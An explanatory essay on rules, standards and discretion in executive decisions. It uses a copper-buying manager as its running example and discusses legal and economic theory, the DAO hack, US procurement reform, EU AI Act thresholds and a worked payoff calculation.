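# Rigidity and flexibility in executive decisions, and the case for continuing human discretion

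## The argument and its terms

Executive decisions are the choices that managers, boards, ministers and officials make about how to run an organisation or carry out a policy. They can decide in advance, by writing down what is to happen, or wait until the occasion comes. Economists and lawyers have long debated the two approaches, usually as "rules versus discretion". Software has widened the scope for deciding in advance, because a company can now have a machine apply its instructions around the clock. The opposing argument is that many executive decisions should stay open and in human hands, because circumstances change in ways that nobody can list beforehand.

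The law professor Frank Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, illustrates the argument with a manager who buys raw materials for a company. The owners instruct the manager to buy at a specific price. Suppose they set a price of $9,000 a tonne for copper. If the market then falls to $8,000, a manager who follows the instruction misses the saving.

The obvious fix is to tell the manager to buy at the lowest price on offer, perhaps by a certain date. That would handle a falling market, but a purchase can go wrong for reasons other than price. Fagan mentions doubts about the quality and durability of a supplier's materials, and rumours that a supplier is on bad terms with its workforce or its regulators. The cheapest copper may come from a smelter that is about to close. The owners could add a clause for each of these problems, such as requiring a purity certificate or banning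 suppliers with a strike pending, but the clauses would cover only problems that somebody had already thought of. They would not cover an unforeseen contingency, which is a circumstance missing from the rule because nobody thought of it. Fagan puts the number of relevant factors at thousands in one sentence and at millions a little later, though neither figure is a count. He argues that a company gives its manager latitude to deal with whatever its instructions leave out.

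Fagan's article is about who owns AI software that nobody can trace to an owner. The copper buyer's problem takes up one paragraph of its introduction, which mentions only "raw materials". Fagan is not arguing for human managers, and he thinks that delegating to a manager loses value wherever the owners can compute the best decision themselves or have a machine do it continuously.

### Rules, standards and discretion

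"Pay $9,000 a tonne" is a rule, an instruction that settles in advance what to do when stated facts are present. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the speed limit as his example. A driver breaks the law by exceeding 65 miles an hour, and no other circumstance matters. "Buy on reasonable terms" is a standard, which sets a test but leaves someone to apply it when the decision is made or when the purchase is reviewed afterwards.

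Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two entirely by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts, while a judge or other adjudicator sets a standard's content afterward, when applying it. Rules therefore typically cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. In the copper case, owners who write a careful purchasing rule do the work once, at the start. Under "reasonable terms", the manager has to work out what is reasonable for every order, and an auditor may have to work it out again.

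Rules and standards differ by degree. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compares a rule that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply with a standard that simply forbids releasing "hazardous substances". But if everyone knows that the adjudicator will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, Kaplow treats the standard as essentially a rule, whatever its wording. Similarly, a company manager who knows that the board judges what is "reasonable" by the month's average price on the metal exchange is working under something very close to a rule.

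Kaplow also separates timing from detail, which people often confuse. Rules can be more subtle than standards in practice. A standard leaves room to consider everything, but adjudicators have limited time and may consider rather little. He observes that tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked an open question about the right tax or the right precaution. He notes that the benefits of detail matter for contracts and the internal organisation of firms as well as for law.

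A contingent rule uses detail of this kind to prescribe different actions for different listed circumstances. The copper buyer's rule might be to take 500 tonnes if the price is under $8,500, 200 if it is between $8,500 and $9,500, and none above that unless stocks have dropped below two weeks' use. "Buy at the lowest price" is also a contingent rule, in compressed form, since the purchase depends on the quotations received. Governments use contingent rules widely, and Fagan mentions tax thresholds that move with inflation. The action can vary a great deal under such a rule, but the list of facts that may change it stays fixed until someone rewrites the rule.

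Discretion is authority to choose among permitted actions by one's own judgement of the case. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, offers a test under which an official has discretion if the law permits more than one choice even when the facts are clear. If the copper buyer's rule is "buy at the lowest price", the manager may have to work hard to collect every quotation, but only one purchase is then permissible (ties aside), so the job takes skill and involves no discretion. If the rule is "buy on reasonable terms", three suppliers out of five might pass, and the manager picks among the three. Standards and discretion therefore often go together, but they are not the same thing, since a severe auditor could decide that only one of the five offers was reasonable.

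Continuing discretion is discretion that its holder keeps over time and that no earlier decision has removed. A manager who buys month by month has it, while one who signs a five-year fixed-price contract exercises discretion once and then has little left, at least over price, until the contract ends.

The five-year contract is also a commitment, meaning a promise or device that makes it hard or impossible to choose differently later. A promise that is easy to break is not a commitment. *Time Consistency*, a primer on economic policy from Money and Banking, draws this distinction for policymakers, whose promises lack credibility unless some institution or practice makes it hard for their successors to break them. A rule, likewise, need not be a commitment. If the owners can cancel the $9,000 instruction with a telephone call, they have bound the manager but not themselves. If they sign a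 contract with a penalty clause, they bind themselves too, and the supplier can plan on the order.

### Companies and governments

The copper buyer works for a company. A purchasing officer in a ministry faces much the same market, but the two get their latitude from different sources. A company's owners hand control of the business to managers, as corporate law encourages, on terms that include duties of loyalty and care. If a board wants its manager to weigh a supplier's labour relations, it can tell the manager to do so.

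An official's discretion has to come from law. The Court of Claims (1974), a former US court for claims against the federal government, relied on *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines the discretion of public functionaries as "a power or right conferred upon them by law" to act on their own judgement and conscience. The court concluded that the Assistant Secretary of Commerce, whose decision was in dispute, "had a choice within certain bounds". Agencies make such choices daily. The *Tulane* article lists whether to prosecute someone, whether to grant a licence, whom to hire and which standard of conduct to adopt.

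US federal purchasing offers an example close to Fagan's. Under *Subpart 15.1* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government buyers, an agency may weigh price against other factors and accept an offer that is not the cheapest. The extra benefit must merit the extra cost, and the buyer must record the reasons for the trade-off. A separate procedure awards the contract to the cheapest offer that meets the technical requirements. Section *15.101-2* limits the choice between the two procedures by requiring contracting officers outside the Department of Defense to avoid the lowest-price procedure, as far as practicable, when they are mainly buying things such as cybersecurity services, health care services or personal protective equipment. Lawmakers decided that "lowest price" was a poor instruction for certain purchases, and they put that judgement into another rule.

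The regulation is now being revised, with the stated aim of allowing more discretion. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes the most comprehensive rewrite in over 40 years, intended to move the text from rules to principles, and lists contracting officers' discretion first among four categories of change. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, a law firm's summary, the council in charge issued interim replacements for every part of the regulation during fiscal year 2025 and is now seeking public comment on permanent ones. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) says the proposals include a comprehensive review of the rules, with public input, at least every four years. The federal government is making these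 changes through rulemaking, which leaves a public record but takes longer than the internal memorandum a company could use to give its buyers more discretion.

### Programs, models and agents

Fagan contrasts the flexible manager with decision-making that is "rigid and pre-programmed". Software can take over the copper buyer's job in at least three ways, and only one of them fits that description well.

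A pre-programmed system carries out instructions that its programmers fixed when they wrote it. For example, someone enters the contingent rule's price bands into a program, and the program places the orders. *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's site for the Act, excludes such software from the Act's scope, describing it as systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The recital distinguishes AI systems by their capability to infer, which means deriving outputs, or whole models, from the data they receive.

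A trained model is software whose behaviour engineers have fitted to past examples instead of writing it out. The company might feed in ten years of purchases, with prices, suppliers and how each delivery turned out, and obtain a model that scores new offers. No one has written down the rule by which it scores them, and it may respond to patterns that no buyer ever noticed. It can still be quite fixed in use. The recital speaks of adaptiveness after deployment as something an AI system "could exhibit", so a model that goes on learning on the job is a possibility and not part of the definition. (The legal category is also wider than trained models, because it takes in some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded by hand.)

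An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. For example, a company might tell an agent to keep its factory supplied with copper, and the agent would read the trade press, ask for quotations, question a supplier about a late shipment and place an order. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. A post on its AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, summarises the result, describing agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. The post reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several coordinated agents divide up a complex objective and work on it for long periods with minimal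 human supervision.

An instruction to an agent can be as open as an instruction to a person. "Keep the factory supplied with copper on reasonable terms" is a standard whether a person or an agent receives it, and an agent free to choose among three acceptable suppliers is doing at least some of what the manager did.

### The five claims

With these terms the argument for continuing human discretion comes apart into five claims.

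1. Circumstances change in ways that nobody can list in full beforehand. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict the opposite for law, with machines translating legislative goals into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios".

2. A decision fixed in advance will therefore sometimes be wrong. Kaplow's work supplies the main reply, which is that the authors of a rule can make it as fine-grained as they are willing to pay for, and that more precise commands generally produce better behaviour.

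3. Someone who decides later knows more and will choose better. Sceptics doubt that people use such freedom well, and Milton Friedman wanted fixed rules for economic policy partly because governments know too little about when, and how strongly, their measures will act.

4. The gain from choosing later exceeds the cost of leaving the matter open. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argue that a government which always picks the best action for the current situation can end up with worse results than one that keeps to a rule, because people act today on what they expect it to do tomorrow.

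5. The one who decides later should be a person. Fagan himself is the opponent here, since he expects the need for directors' oversight to erode as machines come to do more tasks better than people.

The third claim combines two assertions, one of which could be true without the other, because a manager who has more information in June than the owners had in January might still make worse use of it. The fourth claim is a comparison whose result can differ from one decision to the next, so at most it supports leaving many decisions open, not all of them. Fagan's own counterexample is an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and collects payment with nobody in charge.

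Claims (1) to (4) support flexibility in general, and none of them mentions people. A company that accepted all four could, without contradiction, replace its copper buyer with an AI agent that has wide latitude over suppliers and prices. Only (5) gives the company a reason to keep the buyer.

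## Why instructions cannot cover every future case

The claim that nobody can list every circumstance in advance goes back at least to Plato's *Statesman* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), in which a visitor to Athens argues that a wise king governs better than any set of laws. He reasons that no simple rule can suit everyone for all time, because people and their actions differ and nothing in human life stays still. He compares law to "a stubborn and ignorant man" who lets nobody depart from his orders or even ask a question, even if something better has turned up since he gave them.

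The visitor then explains why cities still have laws. An athletics trainer with a large class cannot work out what suits each body, so he sets exercises that suit most. Likewise, a ruler cannot sit beside every citizen for life. Written rules also help when the expert is away, as when a physician leaving on a long journey writes down instructions for his patients. But if he comes home early and finds the winds have changed, which Greek doctors thought important for health, he would look ridiculous if he insisted on the old instructions.

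The physician can safely discard his own rules because he knows medicine. Plato's speakers agree that a city of a thousand people would not contain even fifty who understand ruling as well as the physician understands medicine. Later in the dialogue, the visitor recommends strict obedience to law wherever no ruler with that understanding is available.

Aristotle argues in Book 5 of *The Nicomachean Ethics* that laws sometimes need correcting. Laws must be general, but on some matters no general statement is right, so lawmakers write what holds in most cases, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the subject matter, not the lawmaker. When a law does not fit a case, he recommends deciding as the lawmaker would have done had he been present. He calls this equity and compares it to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape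 of the stone.

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke gives the executive a power to correct the law. He calls it prerogative, "the power of doing public good without a rule", and it extends to acting against the letter of the law. He justifies it partly because legislators cannot foresee everything, and partly because a legislature is not always in session and is too large and slow to act in time. His example is a man who pulls down an innocent neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading. A legislature could foresee a town fire and easily write an exception for it, so the example shows that laws omit cases but not that they must. Locke's point about slowness would hold even for a legislature that had thought of fires but had not yet met to vote on them. He also says that when weak princes used prerogative for private ends, the people passed laws to define its limits.

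Hamilton went further in *Federalist No. 23*, a newspaper essay of December 1787 supporting the proposed US Constitution. He argued that the powers needed for the common defence "ought to exist without limitation" because nobody can foresee or define the emergencies a nation will face or the means it will need. He was writing about the powers of the federal government as a whole, not one official's discretion. He thought the point was nearly self-evident and left opponents to show that the dangers fall within fixed limits. But unforeseeable dangers do not by themselves justify unlimited powers. The Constitution he was defending forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Congress can obey that limit without knowing anything about the next war.

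All four writers hold that rules cannot cover every case, but they give different reasons, which later work separates further. Someone writing a rule may not know how likely each case is. They may not think of a case, may find that it takes too much effort to describe or prove, or may not have decided what they want to happen in it. There may also be too many combinations of facts to go through.

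### Unknown odds

A rule can still work when conditions change. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) observes that if all change followed unchanging laws that everyone knew, people could predict it indefinitely far ahead. Chance would also do little harm if businesses knew every possible outcome and its probability, because losses across many ventures would become a fixed cost.

Knight distinguishes three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the odds of a fair die from its shape. An insurer has to count past fires among similar houses to find the odds of a house fire. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few other decisions are like this one. The manufacturer can only estimate the odds, and then estimate how good that estimate is. Knight calls measurable odds "risk" and unmeasurable odds "uncertainty".

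The difference matters to the owners in Fagan's copper example, who want to tell their manager how much extra to pay for a reliable supplier. Suppose trade records show that suppliers of a certain type fail to deliver one time in twenty, and that each failure costs the company $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 an order, so the owners can sensibly tell the manager to pay up to $50,000 more per order for a supplier who never fails. But if the supplier is a new mine in a country that has just changed its government, the owners have no record to consult, and any figure they set will be a guess.

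Unknown odds are a reason to distrust a rule, but they don't by themselves justify trusting a manager to decide later, because the manager may also be guessing. Knight himself says that for a single decision it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable, since people turn their opinion into rough odds and act on it. Leaving the choice open helps only if something useful becomes known in the meantime.

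Knight argues that when owners have no comparable factory extensions by which to judge a new one, they can often look at how the same manager's earlier decisions of every kind turned out. He thinks businesses rely on this constantly, and that the ability to judge correctly is the main thing that makes a person valuable to them. He admits that such a record is weak statistical evidence, because no one can cleanly separate the manager's skill from luck.

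### Cases missing from the list

In the new mine example, the owners had at least considered that a delivery might fail. Knight also mentions events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. These are unforeseen contingencies in the full sense, because whoever writes the rule assigns them no odds at all.

A natural response is to make the list longer. Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, an earlier essay on machine learning in law, argues that adding variables cannot cover all future states, because a computation needs an input before it can give an output and a new idea supplies no input until somebody has it. He imagines the Go champion Ke Jie changing the rules so that players can capture pieces only at the edges of the board. Ke would easily beat AlphaGo, the program that mastered the ordinary game, until its makers had retrained it.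 (Fagan draws here on the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who holds that machines learn only from patterns that recur in a similar enough context.)

Fagan supports the argument with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he takes to show that truly spontaneous events exist. The copper example doesn't depend on this claim, because a rival could invent a substitute for copper through ordinary causes and the owners who wrote the purchasing rule would still have known nothing about it. Fagan acknowledges that the Go example is limited, since retraining closes the gap. The change defeats a fixed program only until someone notices and responds.

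People who write instructions leave out some cases deliberately. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist when people could buy every service on the market. Part of his answer is that the longer a contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to forecast what they will want, and the less they wish to specify it. The supplier may not mind which of several tasks they do, while the buyer minds a good deal but does not yet know which to ask for. They therefore agree on general terms and leave the details until later. An employment contract does this when it states only the limits within which the employer may give directions. Coase thinks a firm is likely to emerge where buyers need such an arrangement.

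Coase adds that this matters much more for labour than for goods, because the parties to a sale of goods can state the main items in advance and leave only minor details for later. Copper, for example, has standard grades and a published price, so a complete contract is easier to write for copper than for the manager who buys it, whose job includes dealing with whatever problems arise years later.

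Economists now call such agreements incomplete contracts. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists three reasons that the literature gives for them. The parties may fail to foresee some circumstances, or be unable to describe them. They may find a circumstance they do foresee too costly to include. Or a court may be unable to establish whether a circumstance has occurred, a problem that even perfect foresight would not solve. Everyone in the copper trade might know that a smelter's managers and workers have stopped speaking to each other, but a clause that depends on "bad labour relations" is of little use if neither side could prove them to a judge.

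### Unsettled aims

Aristotle's remedy was to decide as the lawmaker would have done. This works if the lawmaker has a view about the case, even an unspoken one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers often have no such view, because they are relatively ignorant of the facts that may arise and their aims are relatively indeterminate.

Hart's example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Its drafters wanted quiet and had cars in mind, and the rule clearly applies to an ordinary car. It is less clear whether the rule covers a child's electric toy car. Part of the difficulty is the word "vehicle", whose meaning is clear in central cases and doubtful at the edges, a feature of general words that Hart called open texture. But a dictionary would not settle the matter, because the drafters had never weighed a little noise against a child's pleasure.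 Whoever decides the case has to choose between the two, and that choice makes the aim of the rule more definite than it was before.

The copper company could meet the same difficulty. Its owners want low costs and a good name, and for years the two aims do not conflict. Then a smelter offers copper at two-thirds of the usual price, and a newspaper reports that villagers downstream are falling ill. The owners may have foreseen that smelters pollute. But they have not decided how much money they would give up, and on how much evidence, to avoid buying from a smelter that might be poisoning people, and they cannot learn this from more data about copper.

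Hart's indeterminacy of aim is harder to remove than ignorance of fact because better forecasting does not reduce it. It is also less common than a list of puzzling examples suggests. Hart insisted that rules have a large core of clear cases, which covers most of life. Even when the owners' aim is unsettled, the decision does not automatically pass to the manager. The owners could ask the manager to bring such cases back to them, and settle their aim when they have a real offer in front of them.

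### Too many combinations

A contingent rule needs an answer for every combination of the facts it mentions. If each fact is a yes or no, every added fact doubles the number of combinations, so n facts give 2ⁿ. Ten facts give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Fagan mentions two figures for the number of relevant factors in the copper purchase. The lower one, a thousand, would give a number of combinations with more than 300 digits.

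The arithmetic is correct, but it overstates the difficulty, because one rule can cover many combinations. "Reject any supplier with a strike pending" covers half of them. Ten independent grounds for rejection need ten lines, not 1,024. A formula can add up points for price, purity and delivery time, and a computer can run it on a thousand factors in an instant.

Knight had explained in general terms why this works. The objects that bear on a decision vary so much that "only an infinite intelligence could grasp all the possible combinations", but people can still make decisions because the variety comes from a limited number of properties that recur and stay fairly constant. A buyer can apply a rule about purity without knowing anything else about a particular shipment.

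The doubling becomes a problem when facts interact. A pending strike may be a reason to avoid a supplier, unless the company holds six months of stock, in which case the strike may be a reason to buy cheaply, unless the supplier is also close to bankruptcy. Each "unless" makes the effect of one fact depend on others, and rules that simply add or reject no longer give the right answer. Whoever writes the rule also has to check what it does in combinations that nobody has yet seen. More computing power reduces this obstacle more than it does the other three, and Casey and Niblett propose their vast catalogue of commands to overcome it. But even with a machine that could hold a billion cases, someone would still have to think of the facts in advance and decide what they wanted.

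### Contracts about payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, accept that people often cannot describe future events, but argue that this need not leave them worse off. The parties to a contract ultimately care about their payoffs. If they can say today what gains and losses are possible, and how likely each is, they can write the contract in those terms and fill in the physical details once they know them.

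Maskin shows how in a later paper. Suppose a laboratory is to develop a new alloy, which nobody can yet describe, for a cable company. The laboratory's research will raise the alloy's value to the company, and the company will invest in a component that lowers the laboratory's production cost. When the alloy is ready, both sides will know its value and cost, but a court will not be able to verify either.

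The contract requires the company to announce the alloy's value and the laboratory to announce its cost. The price is the sum of the two announcements plus a constant agreed at the start. For example, if the alloy is worth 100 to the company and costs the laboratory 30 to make, and the constant is −50, honest announcements give a price of 80.

The company values the alloy at 100 but would like to announce a value of 60 and pay only 40. If it does, the laboratory may challenge the announcement. The company must then pay the laboratory a fine, for example 50, and choose between buying the alloy for 80 and not trading at all. A company that really valued the alloy at 60 would not buy. Because this company values it at 100, it gains 20 by buying, but the purchase shows that it lied, and it pays 130 in all for something worth 100. If the laboratory challenges an honest announcement, the challenge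 fails and the laboratory must pay a penalty of twice the fine. With large enough fines, both sides do best by telling the truth.

Honest announcements also give both sides the right incentives to invest. If research adds 10 to the value of the alloy, the price rises by 10 and the laboratory receives the full gain. If the company's component cuts the cost by 10, the price falls by 10 and the company keeps the full saving. Each therefore invests as much as it would have under a contract that described the alloy perfectly.

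Maskin and Tirole call the general result an irrelevance theorem, and it rests on several assumptions. The parties agree on the probabilities of all their possible payoffs. Both eventually learn the true state of affairs, and a court can check whether a proposed action is feasible. In the basic version, the parties can also bind themselves not to renegotiate. Finally, the theorem requires what Maskin and Tirole call welfare-neutrality, which means that the best contract leaves the parties equally well off in any two situations with the same possible payoffs.

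That last condition can fail when an owner who does not mind risk hires a salesperson whose effort she cannot observe. She values an extra dollar equally whether profits are high or low, so a description in terms of preferences does not distinguish the two situations. But the best contract pays the salesperson differently in each, because profit is evidence of effort. Maskin and Tirole give this as a case outside the theorem, though they find that most models in the incomplete-contracts literature satisfy their conditions.

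The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore answered by attacking the assumption that the parties would not renegotiate. Maskin illustrates the problem with the penalty for a failed challenge. The penalty has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the company would have a reason to make valid challenges fail. But once the two sides are about to pay an outsider, they would both rather cancel that clause and split the money. If the company expects a share, it again has a reason to lie. Hart and Moore, and separately Ilya Segal, built models with an enormous number of possible states in which such mechanisms leave the parties no better off than having no contract.

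Maskin replies that Hart and Moore's conclusion depends on the parties being indifferent to risk. He replaces the fixed penalty with a bet in which the laboratory has an even chance of paying the company a very large sum or receiving the same sum from it. A cautious laboratory wants to avoid the bet, so it will not challenge without good cause. The company gains nothing from the bet on average, so it has no reason to sabotage a valid challenge. This is an effective answer to Hart and Moore's logic, but few finance directors would sign such a contract, and Maskin says he offers the mechanism for teaching, not as a description of real practice.

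The assumption about payoffs is more doubtful. To know the odds of losing $1 million on the alloy from any cause, the parties must know the odds of losing it from causes they have never thought of. Knight's manufacturer could not give a reliable figure even for a factory extension he had thought about carefully. The theorem removes the need to describe contingencies but still assumes that the parties know the probabilities. Maskin largely concedes this. He says that he has relied "exceedingly heavily" on people's ability to foresee payoffs, that this may be too much to expect of them, and that nobody had yet produced a useful model of people with realistically limited foresight. Tirole (1999), surveying the field, likewise points to a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that they find contingencies too costly to write down.

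Even on its own terms, the theorem does not show that instructions can cover every case. In Maskin's example, the company and the laboratory look at the finished alloy, announce what they know and decide whether to challenge. They fix just the procedure in advance, and it works only because informed parties are there later to carry it out.

### Indexing

A simpler way to make a rule adapt is to tie it to a published number. If a supply contract sets its price per tonne equal to the exchange price of copper, a fall from $9,000 to $8,000 on the exchange lowers the contract price to $8,000. The company gets the saving that Fagan's manager missed without anyone exercising discretion, so indexing fully solves the falling-market case with which Fagan begins. Governments index pensions to inflation in the same way.

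A contract indexed to a published price works because its drafters foresaw which quantity would change, if not by how much. They also assumed that the published number would continue to measure what they cared about. In March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. The exchange cancelled that day's trades and suspended trading for about a week, which left contracts tied to its daily nickel price without a price to use. Careful drafters add a second index in case the first fails, but that too provides only for a problem they have thought of.

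### The DAO

In 2016 a group of programmers and investors tried to run a fund on instructions alone. The fund, called The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation"), was a program on Ethereum, a blockchain, or ledger kept jointly by many independent computers. By the end of May, investors had put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. They would vote on projects, and the program would pay out the money. Under the terms of the sale, the code took precedence over any explanation of it in ordinary language.

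On 17 June an attacker began to drain the fund through a function that let investors leave with their share. The function sent the money before reducing the investor's recorded balance. The attacker wrote a receiving program that called the function again as soon as a payment arrived. Because the balance had not yet changed, the fund kept paying until the attacker had moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the total. The fund's rules then required the attacker to wait several weeks before spending it.

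A program does something definite with whatever input it receives, and this one did what its programmers had written. They had not thought of a recipient that would call back in the middle of a payment. A set of instructions can therefore specify a result for every case and still include results that nobody wanted.

The users then had to decide whether they had meant what they said about the code being final. Some argued that the attacker had only used the contract as written, and someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter making the same argument. Others thought it absurd to let a programming error override what every investor had understood. On 20 July most users adopted a changed version of the ledger, which moved the ether to where the investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept using the unaltered ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. The dispute fits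 Hart's account, because the users had agreed on finality without settling what it was for, and they gave incompatible answers when they had to decide.

The reversal also bears on Maskin and Tirole's assumption that parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. Software running on thousands of separate computers was about the strongest such commitment anyone had built, yet most of its users undid the result in just under five weeks. Ethereum's users kept a power of correction that is not written into its code, and they have used it selectively. When a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether in November 2017, in wallets that ran on code from the company Parity, proposals to restore the money failed.

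### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a rule that lawmakers openly expected to go out of date. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk", including testing the models, protecting them from theft and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers could not list the dangerous abilities of models that did not yet exist, so they based the rule on the number of arithmetical operations used in training, which developers can count. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have capabilities high enough for the extra duties to apply.

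Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, and a model can also gain capability from computation it does after training, while working on a question. The lawmakers foresaw this change but could not adjust the threshold for it the way pensions are adjusted using the consumer price index, because there was no accepted measure of capability.

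The EU AI Act leaves room for discretion around its threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. A company above the threshold may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, after considering factors such as its size, its training data and how many people use it. Article 51 also lets the Commission amend the threshold as technology changes, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new law.

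Under the Act's original timetable, the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine the providers of these models followed on 2 August 2026. Using the power to amend is quicker than passing legislation, but it still takes time. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another three, so a threshold that the Commission finds wrong in January may still be in force in July.

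## What it is worth to decide later

A rule that will sometimes be wrong can still be the best choice if it is rarely wrong or if its mistakes do little harm. The second and third claims therefore require estimates of how much a fixed decision loses when conditions change and how much of that loss someone who decides later would recover.

### Choosing before and after

Decision theorists describe the problem with a set of actions *a*, a set of possible states of the world *s*, and a payoff *u(a, s)* for each pair. Someone who has to fix the action now will pick the one with the best average payoff, which is worth

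max over *a* of E[*u(a, s)*],

where E stands for the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who sees the state first will pick the best action for that state. Before anyone knows the state, the right to do so is worth

E[max over *a* of *u(a, s)*].

The second quantity is never smaller than the first. In every state, a manager who decides later can choose any action that the company's owners might have fixed in advance, or a better one if there is one. The manager therefore does at least as well in every state, and so on average. The two quantities are equal if a single action is best in every state. For example, a company with only one possible supplier gains nothing by choosing its supplier later.

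The proof assumes that the manager sees the state correctly, wants what the owners want and loses nothing by waiting, and that all the original actions are still available.

### A worked example

Suppose the copper buyer's company can order from its usual supplier, who is cheap (action A), or from a dearer one who keeps copper in a nearby warehouse (action B). Conditions change if the usual supplier's smelter shuts down, which would stop the factory. The payoffs per order, in thousands of dollars, are:

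| | Conditions hold | Conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| A: usual supplier | 100 | −200 |
| B: warehouse supplier | 40 | 50 |

If the chance of a change is 10%, the rule "always A" is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and "always B" is worth 41. A manager who always knows whether the smelter is running will choose A nine times in ten and B otherwise, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. Perfect discretion therefore adds 25 per order over the better rule.

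A contingent rule, "A, unless the smelter has closed", could earn the same 95 if the owners think of the shutdown in advance and can check for it. Discretion has an advantage over a well-written rule only for changes the rule leaves out. The owners have no reliable probability for those changes to use in place of the 10%, so the example shows only how to do the calculation when the odds are given.

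Real managers make two kinds of mistake. They may raise a false alarm, switching to B although nothing has changed, which costs 60. Or they may miss a change and stay with A, which costs 250. If *f* is the share of normal orders that bring a false alarm and *m* is the share of changes the manager misses, discretion is worth

95 − (0.9 × 60)*f* − (0.1 × 250)*m* = 95 − 54*f* − 25*m*.

Discretion earns less than the rule once 54*f* + 25*m* exceeds 25, where *f* is the share of normal orders that set off a false alarm and *m* is the share of changes the manager misses. A manager who misses a fifth of all changes can raise false alarms on up to 37% of normal orders and still do at least as well as the rule. A manager who never reacts has *f* = 0 and *m* = 1, and earns 70, the same as the rule.

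At a 10% chance of change, then, even a rather jumpy manager beats the rule. The result is very different when change is rare:

| Chance of change | Rule "always A" | Perfect discretion | Gain | False alarms that cancel the gain, if the manager misses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 95 | 25 | 46% |
| 5% | 85 | 97.5 | 12.5 | 22% |
| 1% | 97 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 99.7 | 99.95 | 0.25 | 0.4% |

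If each of 1,000 orders has a 1% chance of change, about ten will face a shutdown. A manager who catches all ten saves the company 250 each time, or 2,500 in total. But if the manager also raises false alarms on 5% of the 990 normal orders, those roughly 50 false alarms cost 60 each, or nearly 3,000. The company would have done better with the rule, even though its manager never missed a shutdown. When change is rare, nearly all orders are normal, so there are far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a shutdown.

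The manager in this example has useful information but loses money by trusting it too much. Only about one alarm in six is genuine, and with these payoffs B is the better choice only if the chance of a shutdown is above roughly 19%. A manager who knew how often the alarms were false would have stayed with A. The freedom to act on information can therefore hurt a company, but only if the manager weighs the information incorrectly. Whether people in such jobs keep their false alarms below 4% would have to be measured.

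How much false alarms matter also depends on what a missed change would cost. Suppose a shutdown would ruin the company, so that A pays −20,000 instead of −200. At a 1% chance of change, the best rule is now "always B", worth about 40, and the manager uses discretion to choose the cheap supplier when it is safe. Perfect discretion is still worth 99.5, but a manager who misses 30% of shutdowns does worse than the rule even without a single false alarm. When a rare change would be disastrous, the cautious rule is the better one, and missed changes are a more costly mistake than false alarms.

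Discretion is worth most when the chance of change is intermediate and neither rule is clearly better for the owners. With the original payoffs, the gain from perfect discretion peaks at about 48, when the chance of change is near 19% and the two rules are equally good.

### Who sees the change

Error rates depend partly on who decides. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much economically useful knowledge is about particular circumstances of time and place, and is never all in one location. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, a business nobody could work out from national shipping figures.

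Hayek was writing against central economic planning. A planner has to work with statistics, and statisticians produce totals by treating things that differ in place and quality as identical. The planner must therefore leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", a phrase that Econlib's study guide, *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asks readers to consider. The guide also asks why Soviet planning might have failed worse in farming than in manufacturing, as some economists have claimed. A likely answer is that soil and weather differ from field to field and from week to week, while steel mills are much alike.

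A company's head office has the planner's difficulty on a smaller scale. Its stock report may show 500 tonnes of copper without showing that 300 of them are stuck at a port on strike, which the buyer knows from phoning the port this morning. In the terms of the worked example, the buyer's *f* and *m* are lower than the owners' would be if they decided from the report. This is a reason to let the buyer decide, even if the owners are smarter.

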